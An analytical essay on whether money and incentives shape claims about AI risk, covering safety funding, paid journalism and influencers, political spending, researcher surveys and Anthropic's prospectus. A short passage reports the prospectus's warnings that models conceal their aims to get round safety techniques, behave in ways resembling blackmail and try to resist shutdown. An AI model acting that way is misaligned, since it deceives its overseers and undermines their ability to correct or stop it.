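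Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the company's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, a co-founder with a 1 per cent stake would have $15 billion in shares and would have pledged $12 billion of it. Anyone running a safety group can see that a few people at Anthropic may be able to fund the entire field.

Budgets that depend on share prices can also fall with them. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if leading developers lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Suppose a group gets three-quarters of its income from donors who hold half their wealth in AI shares. An 80 per cent fall in those shares would reduce the donors' wealth by 40 per cent, and if they cut their giving in proportion, the group would lose 30 per cent of its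 income.

The failure of FTX in November 2022 was worse. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had committed about $160 million in less than a year, partly to AI safety. The fund's staff resigned within days and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. One commenter on Chen's questions thought that losing money in an AI crash might not matter much, since safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled, but safety organisations would still have staff to pay.

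These holdings give safety groups a reason to want AI companies to prosper, because a successful campaign to slow AI down could reduce the groups' own funding. That complicates Sacks's story about doomsayers trying to strangle the industry. For any single group, though, the financial incentive is tiny. Suppose a group's report makes Anthropic's shares fall by 0.1 per cent. A donor with $1 billion in shares loses $1 million. If he gives away 5 per cent of his wealth each year, he has $50,000 less to give, and a group that receives 2 per cent of his giving loses $1,000.

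An offended donor could withdraw the same group's entire grant, so the personal relationship threatens its independence more than the share price does. The Center for AI Safety has received grants from Open Philanthropy but still published its statement against Anthropic just before the share listing. Groups that decided to keep quiet would be harder to notice.

### Paying for journalism

Donors also pay for news coverage of AI. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the nonprofit Tarbell Center for AI Journalism as close to the AI safety movement. In October the center pledged to spend $10 million on mainstream and independent AI reporting by the end of 2027. If a reporter costs $150,000 a year, this would pay for about 50 reporters over those 15 months, which is a lot for a specialised subject.

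Tarbell was already placing reporters in newsrooms. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* describes a year-long programme with nine-month funded placements, and lists *The Guardian*, Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News among the previous year's hosts. Tarbell also offers grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual stories. The grants' focus areas, listed in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *DEADLINE*, include accountability reporting on frontier developers and the use of AI by governments and militaries. Both subjects include many issues other than extinction.

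The money can influence coverage without anyone telling these reporters what to write. The fellowship seeks applicants who are "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", and such people probably worry about AI more than the average reporter. A newsroom that becomes less interested in the subject may lose a reporter someone else was paying for. But a reporter who concluded that the danger was exaggerated could still write an excellent accountability story about a developer that exaggerated it.

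Developers have also funded journalism. Nieman Lab (2024) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were backing a $10 million programme for local news through the nonprofit Lenfest Institute. Half their contribution was in credits for their own products, which cost them less than face value to provide. Unlike Tarbell's funding, which pays newspapers to report on AI, this money was for adopting AI in newsrooms, starting with five that included *The Seattle Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. A newspaper that depends on OpenAI's software may be slower to criticise the company, though plenty of newspapers criticise their suppliers and advertisers.

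### Did a publicity firm help Coxon?

Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported otherwise, citing unnamed sources. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (Pirate Wires, 2026), a post summarising the story, said that a public relations firm called DEY was booking his interviews. DEY represents many prominent people in AI safety. A source with direct knowledge said that the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

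The conservative site RedState repeated the story the next day under the headline *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), which implies more proof than unnamed sources can give. Pirate Wires also has its own interests, since its founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that has invested in AI developers.

The report matters most for judging whether Coxon was honest about who helped him. If DEY began answering his phone after a hundred million people had seen his post, he did what most people in that position would do, and his denial may have been true when he made it. If DEY planned the announcement with him, the denial was misleading. The claim about Soares's bookings suggests that they planned it together, but it rests on only one source.

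Nine days earlier, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had made a broader accusation. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) argues that Coxon feared AI long before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic and belonged to an organised movement that helped him choose his timing. Goertzel also grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". If Goertzel is right, Coxon is a weaker example of a neutral engineer converted by what he saw at work, but his fears would also predate his salary from AI companies.

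### Money against the warnings

In March 2026 allies of President Trump announced Innovation Council Action. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, led the group, and Sacks endorsed it. Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* reported that it planned to spend at least $100 million on the midterms, supporting candidates who favoured deregulation and opposing those who wanted stricter rules. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group would use a scorecard of lawmakers' support for Trump's AI agenda to decide whom to support and oppose.

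The $100 million seems never to have arrived. In November, Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, reported that the group had set up a super PAC and dissolved it without raising or spending anything, and he found no record of donations to other super PACs. Innovation Council Action is a type of nonprofit that discloses less than a super PAC, so it may have spent money elsewhere. It has sponsored a policy event with Breitbart News and registered a lobbyist. But listing the $100 million as money spent against AI regulation repeats the mistake of critics who count the safety movement's future donations.

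Hashim also found that two of the group's three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm that Sacks founded. Craft replied that it had not donated to the group and was not involved in it, and that employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Hashim's employer, the Tarbell Center, has a stake in this argument and publishes *Transformer*, where his article appeared. But the claim about the directors comes from a company filing in Utah, so readers can check it themselves.

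Sacks has more to gain from light rules than most people do. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, says his financial disclosure shows he would benefit greatly from deregulation. In November 2025, *The New York Times* counted 449 holdings with some connection to AI among his technology investments. His spokeswoman said the conflict-of-interest story was false. Many software companies have some connection to AI, so the count overstates how many of his investments depend on AI policy, but the total effect of that policy on his investments is unlikely to be zero.

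Political spending can make financial sense for investors of this kind. A fund with $10 billion in AI companies would recover a $50 million donation if lighter rules raised the value of its holdings by 0.5 per cent. Andreessen Horowitz, which helped launch Leading the Future, has invested in OpenAI and many smaller AI companies. Its partners may well oppose regulation on principle, as many venture capitalists did before they owned any AI shares, but their holdings also give them a financial reason not to reconsider.

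A campaign by Build American AI provides better evidence of payment for particular messages. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explained at the group's launch that it is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future and need not disclose its donors. WIRED later found that influencers had taken money to promote American AI on its behalf, in reporting circulated by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies. One influencer, Uche Madson, told her 412,000 Instagram followers that it was "important we invest in American AI". She labelled the post as an advertisement but didn't name the advertiser.

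Coxon's followers may not have known about DEY, and Madson's followers couldn't see who was paying for her post. But Coxon had given up valuable shares before anyone booked him an interview, while Madson was paid a fee and gave up nothing, so her post is almost no evidence of what she thinks about AI.

### The study of 10,000 posts

Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, an advocacy group that monitors AI companies. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), he tried to trace the backlash against AI safety that followed Coxon's resignation. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can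 do.

Each line of attack spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping network of accounts connected with the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. The network included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Andreessen Horowitz. He also found many posts by people with no known ties to the industry, and some by commentators on the left who consider safety fears industry hype.

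The study is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest helped to spread these attacks, but much weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. A story seen by more than a hundred million people would make its opponents post more that week even if they had never spoken to each other. Because Johnston searched for attacks on AI safety, his sample can't show how large a part they played in the whole debate.

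The same kind of search on people who praised Coxon would very likely have found another overlapping web of accounts, connected by safety groups, shared donors and effective altruism. Showing that either side paid for posts would require invoices or instructions, or at least the same unusual wording from people with no other reason to use it.

Johnston's publication, Model Republic, has looked for such evidence elsewhere. *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* describes people who had posted in suspected campaigns for Influenceable, a firm that pays influencers, and who then suddenly expressed opinions about data centre regulation in Florida. The Midas Project had also found that a participant in an earlier campaign against a bill on AI chip exports was a recruiter for Influenceable. The article describes this as "still not a smoking gun", because the same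 people may take work from several firms.

Johnston accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. This makes his study more believable, but his organisation would lose much of its purpose if he decided that AI companies didn't need watching.

### Sceptics and critics of present harms

Some people who dismiss the warnings run companies that compete with the developers issuing them. Goertzel heads SingularityNET, which is building a decentralised rival to the big developers' AI and has its own cryptocurrency. He wants to build human-level AI himself, so he benefits if the public distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI but doesn't fear the technology. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are a dead end and talk of extinction is misguided. His new company, AMI Labs, raised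 about $1 billion in 2026 to develop a different kind of AI. LeCun held these views for years before he founded it, but he would now have to explain any change of mind to his investors.

Others sell books and newsletters. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025, four months before Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Either pair would find it awkward to say publicly that the other was right. Readers who paid to hear that AI is a swindle, or that it will kill them, may stop reading if the message becomes more complicated.

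Critics of AI sometimes give up a well-known brand. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote a newsletter and a book, both called *AI Snake Oil*, about products that don't work as advertised. In 2025 they renamed the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, after their argument that AI will matter a great deal but will spread slowly, as electricity did.

Critics who focus on AI's present harms depend more on grants. Humanity AI, a fund run by several large foundations, started in October 2025 with a plan to spend $500 million over five years. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the fund has awarded its first $8 million to 12 organisations and set aside another $10 million for an open competition. These organisations work on subjects such as democratic institutions, workers' rights, journalism and education.

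An organisation that takes such a grant to protect workers can't easily spend it on rogue AI, even if its director comes to think that's the bigger problem. Safety groups, in turn, can't easily spend their grants on protecting workers. Both therefore have some reason to describe their own problem as the neglected one. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that warnings of doom draw attention away from present harms while executives get rich. The Intercept, which published the piece, relies on donations from readers who tend to agree with her about executives.

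Grants for one cause don't seem to have come mainly at the expense of the other. Humanity AI's money comes largely from old, general-purpose foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, while safety groups rely on fortunes made in technology.

### Comparing the sums

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. Comparing this with Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion doesn't show that alarm is outspending reassurance by sixteen to one, because the first figure covers donations before a single election and the second combines research, campaigns and money not yet paid.

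| Money | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt's map of safety funding | $2.879 billion | Past grants, transfers and projected commitments |
| Political donations from developers, executives and investors | Over $180 million | Gifts to groups before the 2026 midterms, including groups that want stricter rules |
| The two main AI super PAC networks | $50.7 million | Spending in the 2026 primaries |
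| Innovation Council Action | $100 million | A plan; no known election spending |
| Humanity AI | $18 million | $8 million awarded, $10 million set aside |
| Tarbell Center | $10 million | A pledge for journalism by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, for local news | $10 million | Commitments made in 2024, half of them in credits |

The $180 million includes Anthropic's support for groups that want stronger safeguards, so not all of it went toward dismissing AI risk. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives the $50.7 million figure for the primaries and reports that the two opposing networks spent $21.3 million of it on Alex Bores's race alone. The industry therefore spent much of its political money on an internal dispute.

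The developers are far richer than anyone in the table. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. Anthropic took in about $122 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, which equals Redwood's grant roughly every seven hours. Most of that revenue pays for computing, so it shouldn't be treated as a publicity budget, but Anthropic could easily match any safety group's spending on persuasion.

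Anthropic rarely needs to pay for attention. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes an essay, newspapers report it for free. Safety groups and their opponents have to pay publicists and influencers for a small part of the attention a chief executive gets by posting on his own website.

### The market for attention

People on every side of the debate also gain attention. By 25 September Coxon's resignation thread had 173 million views, according to Johnston. He also cites Blue Rose Research polling which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than in the past year. Views are a poor measure of readers, since scrolling past a post can count as a view. But politicians and editors noticed, and the people attacking Coxon reached some of his audience.

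The best evidence on whether bad news attracts readers comes from experiments at Upworthy, a website known for emotional headlines. Between 2013 and 2015 it routinely showed visitors different headlines for the same story, chosen at random, and recorded which ones they clicked. The random assignment made it very unlikely that differences in clicks came from differences between readers. Claire Robertson, Nicolas Pröllochs and colleagues analysed more than 22,000 of these experiments in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023). The experiments included about 105,000 versions of stories, which Upworthy displayed some 370 million times and readers clicked 5.7 million times.

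The researchers counted positive and negative words in each headline using a standard dictionary. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, while positive words lowered it.

This is a relative increase from a low starting point. Upworthy got about 15,400 clicks for every million times it displayed a story, and one more negative word in the headline would add about 350. An editor who tests hundreds of headlines would still learn to prefer the gloomier ones, and over time that small advantage can change what a website looks like.

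However, the results don't show that fear of AI attracts clicks. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, but words associated with fear reduced them slightly. The data also come from Upworthy's readers a decade ago, not today's readers of AI news, and the stories were mostly about social issues and uplifting events. Each experiment compared headlines for one story, so it can't show whether a newspaper gains more from covering extinction or chatbots that give bad medical advice.

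Rewarding negative words would help sceptics and critics of present harms as much as people who predict extinction. For example, the headline "AI is a failing, overpriced scam" is very negative but doesn't mention extinction.

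## Do people with a stake in AI describe its risks differently?

If commercial interest produces the warnings about AI, we would expect people with nothing to sell to be less worried than people who work for developers. We would also expect founders to have started worrying at about the time they started to profit, and companies to sound most alarmed when they address investors, whose money the warnings are supposed to attract.

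Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks the evidence is so one-sided that the theory is "clearly false". He gives three reasons:

- Experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those who have them.
- The company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies.
- If the corporate plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, isn't neutral. In 2025 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former employees he cites as evidence, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity.

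### Researchers inside and outside the companies

Alexander's best evidence about independent experts is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts. They questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it powerless for good. About 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Researchers seem no less worried now. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

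Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* how she runs these surveys, using the 2023 round, which was very similar, as her example. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 15 per cent took part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The median answer was 5 per cent for several versions of the extinction question and 10 per cent for one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 per cent for one version, so a minority of very worried people pulled the average well above the typical answer.

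Critics think the results lean towards alarm, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One concern is that frightened researchers were more likely to reply. If every researcher who ignored the 2023 survey thought the risk was zero, only about 7 or 8 per cent of everyone invited would put it at 5 per cent or more, so non-response could in principle change the result completely.

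The survey probably didn't overstate concern by attracting worried researchers. Those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent for extremely bad outcomes, and they had no strong reason to seek out the survey. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents called the subject a particular interest. The median was the same in the 2016 survey, five years before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic's publicity can't fully explain academics' worry.

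In 2023, researchers in companies and in universities both gave medians of at least 5 per cent. That is evidence against a very large gap, although one group's median could be 5 and the other's 10. Individual insiders' estimates aren't far outside that range either. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told reporters that the chance of extinction was at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's estimate as between 10 and 25 per cent.

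These percentages aren't all directly comparable, though, because the survey's main question had no deadline, whereas Hubinger gave his 10 per cent for the next decade. A 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2036 is much more alarming than a 10 per cent chance with no time limit.

Researchers' views on timing also seem to vary with their employer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Most of the interviewees who expressed little concern were academics. So Alexander's "just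 as concerned" looks roughly right about whether AI could be catastrophic, but too strong about how soon.

Interview participants gave several explanations for the split, including money. Some sceptical participants said companies answer to investors, so they have a reason to exaggerate. A former company researcher said people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Others said "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. Academics had incentives too. One participant said anyone who raised these scenarios in a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned the fear of losing funding. The interviewers spoke to 25 people and didn't choose them at random, so the interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes.

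People with a stake in AI answer slightly differently when a question directly affects company profits. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 25 per cent of industry researchers thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20 per cent of the British public. Academics sided with the public. However, industry researchers may have had technical reasons for their view.

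Distance from the companies doesn't make people accurate either. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts made by different groups against 18 months of progress. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. AI researchers expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it by even more. Todd suggests that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. He founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, so he has some interest in this conclusion. His scores also cover only what AI can do, so we can't use them to judge whose estimate of extinction risk is better.

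### People who left

Alexander says Kokotajlo now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat to former employees' shares after reporters exposed it, and Kokotajlo kept his, but he didn't know that would happen when he refused. His refusal is hard to explain unless he meant what he said.

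Coxon's departure from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. He says in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that he spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he knew the people he was describing. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

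These cases are strong evidence that some insiders sincerely believe the warnings, but poor evidence of how many do. A researcher who leaves because she finds the fear silly, or because a rival pays better, has no reason to say so publicly. The four former company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed anonymously had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research was.

The best-known people who left AI companies all gave something up, but they didn't form their opinions independently of the colleagues they left, either. Kokotajlo had worked at AI Impacts before he joined OpenAI, and Christiano wrote a well-known paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016.

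Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. He is a better example of someone who left the industry than of an outsider, because he worked at Google for a decade before quitting in 2023 to speak freely. Bengio remained a professor in Montreal, so he is stronger evidence against the corporate-plot theory. LeCun disagrees with both and, as Alexander points out, runs an AI company. Three people are too few to be useful as a statistic, but they show that someone can be alarmed about AI without being paid by a developer, or calm about it despite having a large stake.

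Many insiders have also warned about AI while keeping their jobs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan both signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of frontier companies. The signatories said AI might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. However, they asked the US government only to support developing tools for slowing down, so they gave up far less by signing than they would have by resigning.

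### What the founders said before they had companies

In October 2013, Amodei discussed AI safety strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a conversation whose written record runs to 62 pages. He was a biophysicist at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. His concern therefore can't have begun as a way to sell shares in Anthropic, which he co-founded eight years later.

By July 2017 Amodei was leading a small safety team at OpenAI. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers let safety slip, and that he hoped they could cooperate. According to a *New Yorker* account that Alexander quotes, Amodei then hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI developers that might eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money?" Brockman has since funded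 the campaign against state AI laws.

Amodei's proposals of September 2026 are recognisably the same idea. The 2013 discussion is still better evidence, because by 2017 he earned his living from AI safety and would have found it awkward to decide that it didn't matter.

Dario Amodei has not been most vocal about AI's risks when Anthropic most needed money. In October 2024, five months before Anthropic closed a funding round at a $61.5 billion valuation, he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about the diseases AI might cure and the poverty it might end. If alarm were the best way to raise capital, he would have had reason to write about the dangers instead.

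Altman's case is harder to judge. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be "great companies" first. He co-founded OpenAI in December. So his warnings came before the company, but only by months, and he made them while seeking support from Elon Musk, who was already alarmed about AI. Musk later alleged in court that Altman had exploited his fear of AI to get his money.

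Altman's emphasis has changed since then. In May 2023 he asked senators for a licensing regime. Six months later he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, left out extinction and dwelt on changes to the labour market. In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that AI should slow down. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, or he may have adjusted his message to what each year's audience wanted to hear. Alexander's claim that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies is close to true for Amodei but not true for Altman.

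Amodei's consistency shows that profit didn't create his belief, but it may still have helped sustain it. He has recruited staff, raised money and made his name on the view that AI is extremely dangerous and that a careful company should build it anyway. If he came to doubt either part of that view, he would have to explain himself to many people.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic wrote its October 2026 prospectus for investors, the people whom the warnings are supposed to impress. It does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that it acknowledges this concern even within the company. Nolan and Mills pick out other unusual warnings:

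- Models have become better at getting round safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they are aligned.
- AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.
- Models' abilities may advance faster than the company can develop and test safety measures.
- An AI catastrophe could do more damage than the whole insurance industry is able to cover.

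The section on risk factors runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. But its length isn't a good measure of how worried the company is, because American law lets investors sue over a serious risk that a prospectus leaves out, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which aren't usually associated with a risk of extinction, and its section has 50,400 words by Mills's count.

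Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". In his reading, it mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and it treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He writes that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Mowshowitz has worried about extinction for years and would probably think most corporate documents understate the risk. Even so, the filing does contrast with Amodei's botnet prediction in September.

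The essay and the prospectus also present AI that improves AI differently. The essay says that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and gives this as a reason to slow down. Mowshowitz finds that in the prospectus, AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The two statements are compatible, since a company may want to slow a race that it can't risk losing. But a voter who read only the essay would have a quite different idea of Anthropic's aims from an investor who read only the prospectus.

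Anthropic was restrained in the one document whose purpose was to sell its shares, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the sales-pitch theory, that alarm sells shares. It isn't evidence against the theory of regulatory capture, under which we would expect a company to sound alarmed to lawmakers and calm to investors. Legal caution could also explain the restraint. A lawyer would strike out a prediction about a botnet with a specific date because shareholders might sue if it proved wrong.

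Public warnings carry some legal risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, quotes Anthropic's admission that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". He also observes that the prospectus counts harms as costs to the company. For instance, it does not mention workers who lose their skills because they rely on AI.

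Coxon reported that senior staff sounded less alarmed in the press than among themselves. If he is right, people at Anthropic sound most frightened in private and least frightened in front of investors, roughly the reverse of what the hype theory predicts. However, most of the evidence about private conversations comes from him and a few others who share his fears.

### Sincere people can still be a biased sample

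Alexander is probably right that a plot would be dumb, because the warnings anger the president, supply material for lawsuits and advertise rivals' models along with Anthropic's. But a company's interests can affect what the public hears without anyone planning it.

Selection can make a company's staff sound more worried about AI than the field it recruits from, even if nobody lies or changes their mind. Suppose that 20 of every 100 AI researchers are very worried, and that worried researchers are four times as likely as others to join a company that advertises its concern for safety. Half the company's staff will then be very worried. If those people are also twice as likely as their colleagues to speak in public, two-thirds of the staff the public hears from will be very worried, more than three times the share in the field.

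Self-selection can strongly skew estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the speakers began, the median attendee at a Harvard event on AI risk put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment in the range of 40 to 60 per cent. The median in the 2023 survey of researchers was 5 per cent. Some of this gap reflects a slightly different question and two more years of progress in AI, but most of it is probably because people already worried about AI risk are more likely to attend such an event.

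People worried about AI risk started several of the leading developers, and cited that worry to argue that investors should fund them rather than somebody more careless. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference on superintelligence run by Yudkowsky's institute, which Thiel also funded. Musk and Altman presented OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Many people shared the founders' worry in 2013, but those who now make the front page are mostly the ones who built companies on it. Anthropic could list at $1.5 trillion while giving such warnings, and if the warnings had ruined it, we would hear from its founders much less.

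The same selection effect applies to people who dismiss the risk. An engineer who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense will be more comfortable working for Zuckerberg or Huang, and is more likely to be promoted there.

Outside experts aren't entirely independent either. Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to start an AI safety centre at Berkeley, and it has also supported AI Impacts. Grace says that she has found it easy to raise money for the surveys and so has little reason to please any particular funder. She spends much of the money on paying respondents, to attract people who don't care about the subject. A shared funder might well be why a dozen safety organisations agree with one another, but it can't easily explain the survey answers of conference authors who had barely thought about the question.

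### What funding does to medical research

Medical researchers have measured how money affects the work of people who are mostly honest. For Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed research comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review covered 75 studies, which compared more than 8,000 trials.

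Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, we would expect about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials to find the same. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review, which covered 48 papers, also found sponsored studies less likely to report harms. Lundh and colleagues' 2017 figure for harms was too uncertain to confirm this.

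Sponsored trials did about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment), so the bias must enter elsewhere. Researchers have suggested that sponsors compare their drug with a weak competitor or a poor dose of a good one, publish the flattering analyses, and word their conclusions generously. Conclusions did match results less often in sponsored studies. Sponsors may also pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed, which would be selection of trials rather than distortion of results.

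Trials that compare two companies' drugs show the effect most clearly. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) found that 90 per cent of sponsored comparisons of newer antipsychotic drugs favoured the sponsor's own. Olanzapine beat risperidone in one company's trials and lost to it in another's. The two results can't both be right, but that doesn't mean any individual researcher cheated.

Research may favour its industry sponsor less often when some of the funding comes from elsewhere. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

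These ratios don't transfer to AI. Medical trials follow similar designs and usually disclose who paid for them, so reviewers can group thousands of them by funding source. Claims about extinction have no common design, and only a handful of developers make them. Drug companies also have a consistent interest in showing that their products work and are safe, while a developer's interest depends on the claim. Medicine's findings apply most directly to published test scores and assurances that a model is safe, because developers clearly gain from good news in those areas. They give no reason to expect a company to warn that its own product might kill people.

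The larger difference is that a drug trial shows whether patients recovered, while many claims about AI risk are forecasts that can't yet be checked. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. When optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned forecasts or beliefs about what causes what. Another 19 per cent concerned present facts, and 11 per cent values. LeCun, then at Meta, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written books on the danger, both thought extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

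The study didn't examine what its speakers stood to gain, but it suggests that a stake could influence predictions most. A developer who misstates a test result may get caught, as OpenAI was over the Erdős problems. If his stake only biases his guess about 2030, no one can yet prove him wrong, and he may not notice the bias himself.

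## How much should a claim count when only the claimant holds the evidence?

When a developer says its unreleased model can break into company networks, outsiders usually can't repeat the test. They have to decide how much weight to give the developer's word, and they can give it too much or too little.

Rejecting a claim because of who made it is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Anthropic profits if people think Claude is formidable, but Claude may be formidable anyway. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if talk of danger is profitable, "that doesn’t affect whether the danger is real". The page recommends judging the arguments about AI instead of arguing about executives' schemes.

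That advice is good for arguments but less helpful for testimony. If Soares reasons from public facts, readers can check each step, and his book sales hardly matter. But when an employee reports what a model did in a test nobody else saw, readers have no steps to check, so they need to know why he might be saying it. They can reasonably give his report less weight because he has a stake. They commit the fallacy only if they conclude from his stake that the report is false.

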